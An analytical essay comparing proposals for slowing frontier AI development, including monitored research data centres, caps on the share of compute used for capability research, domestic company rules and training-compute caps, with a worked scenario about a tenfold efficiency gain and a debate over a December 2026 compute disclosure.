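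Plan A separates inference data centres, which run only approved models, from research data centres, where companies do their training and experiments. American and Chinese monitors record what happens in the research data centres. Model weights and some data stay inside, but anyone can ask to see the code and experimental results. To protect the weights, the plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. At that rate, 1,000 gigabytes of weights would take nearly 12 days to copy, but a description of a new training method could be copied almost instantly.

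*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a radical degree of transparency. Roughly speaking, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that a researcher can run. Governments would look at the research, discuss anything that worried them and perhaps agree to ban it.

The main argument for openness is that outside experts could find mistakes in a company's safety case. Companies would also have less reason to search for better algorithms if rivals could copy them immediately. But hidden projects could copy them too. The plan gives a guess that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, compared with about 14 percent if researchers worked in sealed data centres and couldn't leave. If methods improve sixfold a year and these percentages apply on a logarithmic scale, leaks would improve a hidden project's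 methods by a factor of 3.3 a year under full transparency and 1.3 under strict secrecy.

Plan A accepts the larger leak because it treats bad regulation as a bigger worry than hidden projects. To limit the damage, it would slow algorithmic research and get most progress from additional chips, which can't be copied. It would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to transfer, such as huge collections of training tasks.

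Plan A therefore depends on hidden projects being much smaller than declared ones. In one branch of the story, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has 200 million and uses about half of them for AI research. The secret project has about 1/200 of that research compute and advances slowly. Tom Davidson objects that building so many chips while holding back research leaves "dry tinder", because companies could use all of them to improve AI if the deal collapsed.

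The equipment looks affordable. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware for verifying the deal would cost less than $10 billion, adding perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. They also report that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The remaining 1 percent still matters because it would be two million of 200 million H100-equivalents.

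A deal would be far more disruptive if governments needed it before the verification equipment was ready. The forum user David (in Somerville) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen.

### Capping the share of compute used for research

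A less ambitious plan limits how companies divide their chips between research and everything else. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals.

The capability category includes any work that makes AI more capable, even if the work also improves safety. It covers experiments, data preparation, training, and inference by AI systems that help with these tasks. The proposal therefore limits automated research, which a threshold on training compute misses.

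In the proposal's example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 19 percent to serve customers. After the change, it uses 19 percent for capability research and 51 percent to serve customers. Because the company can still earn money from its chips, the proposal costs it much less than turning them off would.

Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and think the delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. Governments should use the year to set up Plan A or MIRI's halt, which Dean and Larsen call Plan S.

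A cap on capability research's share of compute also loosens as companies buy more chips. Cutting that share from 64 to 15 percent reduces the compute for capability research by a factor of 4.3. If a company's total compute then grows 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as chip sales, 15 percent of the new total will equal the original 64 percent after 19 months. To keep the reduction, auditors would have to lower the percentage each year or cap the total as well.

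The audit is the weak point. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would face strong pressure to cheat. A company could run experiments on someone else's chips or label capability research as safety work. To discourage mislabelling, each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had put outside the capability category. Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with further measures. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capability research might be using 21 percent.

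### Rules aimed at companies

Dean and Larsen's cap applies to a company regardless of the size of its models. This helps when algorithms improve quickly, because a developer can't escape the rule by training a powerful model with little compute. The laws in California and New York use company revenue in a similar way, but only in combination with a compute threshold.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways the American government could slow its own companies before any treaty exists. The simplest is a temporary pause during which companies use all their compute to serve customers. This would require almost no preparation, since an auditor would only have to confirm that a company was using its compute for nothing else.

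A longer-lasting rule would set minimum shares, such as 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for everything else. Research would count towards the 25 percent only if the company published nearly all of the code and results. Auditors wouldn't need to decide whether a project was about safety, because a company would gain little from using that compute to make discoveries its rivals could read. The government would also measure the capability of the companies' models and adjust the shares if progress was too fast.

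Lifland and colleagues also suggest letting companies use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. In the long term, they would prefer to have independent assessors estimate the risk each company creates and to limit that risk directly. A company that used a less efficient but safer algorithm would get credit for it. However, the estimates would be subjective, and the limit would be hard to choose. Their example limit of less than 1 percent existential risk per month would still permit more than 11 percent over a year.

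Company rules work best inside one country. Courts can compel an American company to admit auditors, hand over records and answer for false statements. They can also demand its records of chips rented abroad. But American auditors have no right to enter a Chinese laboratory, and the Chinese government has little reason to trust an auditor appointed in Washington. A company might also pay a foreign partner to run experiments that never appear in its own logs.

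Coverage is also limited. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so auditing all three would leave at least 70 percent unexamined. Google and other large American developers hold part of the rest, but auditing them too would still miss hidden clusters and small developers.

Lifland and colleagues reply that domestic rules would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. That seems right for companies that depend heavily on copying, but nobody knows how much copying contributes to Chinese progress. Lifland and colleagues recommend moving to an international agreement as early as possible.

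### A method that cuts training compute tenfold

Suppose a small team at an AI company finds a method that cuts the compute needed for training runs of any size by 90%. If training efficiency ordinarily improves sixfold a year, this equals 15 months of progress. The team makes the discovery on eight H100s in its office, and the company then wants to train a large model.

Suppose first that the cap proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues is in force at 10²⁵ FLOP. The company doesn't have to tell anybody about the method. It trains a model just under the cap, and the chips correctly record a legal run, although the model is as good as one that used to take 10²⁶ FLOP. The first outsiders to notice are probably those who test the finished model, some months after the discovery. The panel then cuts the cap to 10²⁴ FLOP.

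The company already has its model by then. The new cap also hurts companies that don't know the method, because it leaves them with a tenth of the compute and no gain to offset the loss. They therefore have a strong reason to oppose the cut or to get the method themselves, and the method spreads if they get it.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the team breaks the law when it starts the research. A coworker might report the team, or an interviewer might become suspicious, but work on eight chips could easily go unnoticed. When the company plans a monitored run, inspectors see that the technique isn't on the approved list and block the run. The main advantage of this design is that inspectors catch the method before anyone has used it in a large model.

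The company could instead train secretly on 16 unregistered chips, which would pass the 10²² FLOP monitoring threshold in about 18 days. In a year they would perform 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which with the new method is equivalent to 2 × 10²⁴, half of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1. Limited memory would make this harder, but the calculation shows how much the draft relies on keeping the method from spreading. If the method leaked, verifiers would have to lower the registration limit from 16 chips to one or two to keep the same assurance.

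Another problem with inspection is that once American and Chinese inspectors discover the method, either government could use it in a secret project. The treaty would forbid this, but each side would have to rely on spies, informants and searches for chips to find out whether the other was doing it.

Plan A gives outsiders the earliest warning if the team uses a monitored research data centre, because rivals, academics and both governments could read about the experiments while the team was still running them. If the team instead used eight chips in an office, it would leave no public record, and outsiders would notice only when the company brought the method to a research data centre. The governments would then decide whether to allow it.

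Allowing the method and forbidding it both have drawbacks. Suppose a hidden project has 500,000 chips and declared projects have 100 million. If governments allow the method, everyone benefits and the declared projects keep their 200-fold advantage, but AI advances much faster than planned. If governments forbid it, the hidden project can still use it because it is already public, while the declared projects can't, so their advantage in training falls to 20-fold.

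Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, the auditor might see the experiments in the company's logs if the team used company chips. The public would see only the percentage of compute used for capability research. As long as the company stayed under 15 percent, it could use the method immediately without telling anyone. For training, that 15 percent would do as much as 150 percent of the company's compute with the old methods, more than twice the 64 percent it used before the cap. Experiments and staff also limit progress, so the company wouldn't necessarily move twice as fast, but much of the expected one-year delay could disappear.

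The minimum shares suggested by Lifland and colleagues have the same weakness, but the government also measures capability and can raise the shares when a model's score jumps. To offset a tenfold saving completely, it would have to reduce the remaining 5 percent of compute to 0.5 percent. The rule about older models would also help, because the company would have to wait nine months before using the new model to speed up its research.

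None of the designs would reliably reveal the method if a hidden project discovered it and kept it secret.

| Design | What verifiers watch | Likely failure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised cap (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Chips, training compute and, to revise the cap, test scores | The panel reacts after a more capable model exists | Modified chips, supply tracking and lost large training runs |
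| Halt including research (Scher and colleagues) | Chips, training code and researchers | A method leaks to clusters too small to find | Slower progress, restricted research and intrusive inspection |
| Plan A | Large data centres and nearly all the research in them | Hidden projects use published methods | Less than $10 billion for initial hardware, plus the loss of trade secrets |
| Capped research share (Dean and Larsen) | How each company divides its compute | Efficient methods or mislabelled work cancel the cap | Audits and much less capability research |
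| Company rules (Lifland and colleagues) | Compute shares, published safety work and capability | Foreign, small or hidden developers continue | American companies slow down before their rivals agree to |

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the best fit for a regime that must keep a known ability out of reach for many years, because it is designed to stop the method before anyone uses it. It is also the hardest design to enforce and to get governments to accept. Dean and Larsen's cap is much easier to introduce but provides too little time to be enough on its own.

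### The dispute over the December disclosure

In December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which started an argument about designs that monitor large clusters. backslashN thinks Anthropic's statement undermines Plan A, because unmonitored clusters may already be, or may soon be, big enough for someone to exploit the algorithms that the plan would publish.

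In the same discussion, a user called 2001zhaozhao concluded that hidden projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, and that the pause therefore couldn't last as long. The disclosure suggests that leading models need less compute than people thought and that better algorithms are easier to find. Under Plan A, companies would have to share those algorithms with everyone.

Vladimir Nesov replied that the most dangerous abilities may need larger runs, such as the 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP run that Nesov expects for Anthropic's next very large model. Nesov lowered several earlier guesses after the disclosure, including one of 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for that model, although the two figures assume different numerical precisions.

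How worrying this is for Plan A depends on how much hidden compute one assumes. At the speeds used earlier, the 500,000 hidden chips in the plan's scenario could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in six days and 1.5 × 10²⁷ in three months. Plan A therefore already assumes a hidden project that could train models of this size. It predicts that this project would stay behind because declared projects have 200 times as many chips, and it treats compute as a key driver of progress.

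The disclosure weakens that second assumption. If algorithms now contribute more than compute, as Kaplan reports, a 200-fold advantage in chips gives less protection than originally expected, especially when the other side can read the algorithms. But research experiments still require chips, so a hidden project could copy published methods but would struggle to develop many of its own.

The other designs are affected less. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the figure Anthropic gave, so it would still cover any of these models that used more than that. Dean and Larsen's cap doesn't depend on the size of a training run.

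Nesov's argument implies that a regime has more time, but perhaps not much. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, about the detection limit, would need 12 years to perform 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If methods improved sixfold a year, then after about 17 months that cluster could achieve the same result with a one-year run. If Plan A slowed the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the wait would be about six years. Even a design known for monitoring large clusters therefore needs to slow algorithmic research to last until 2040.
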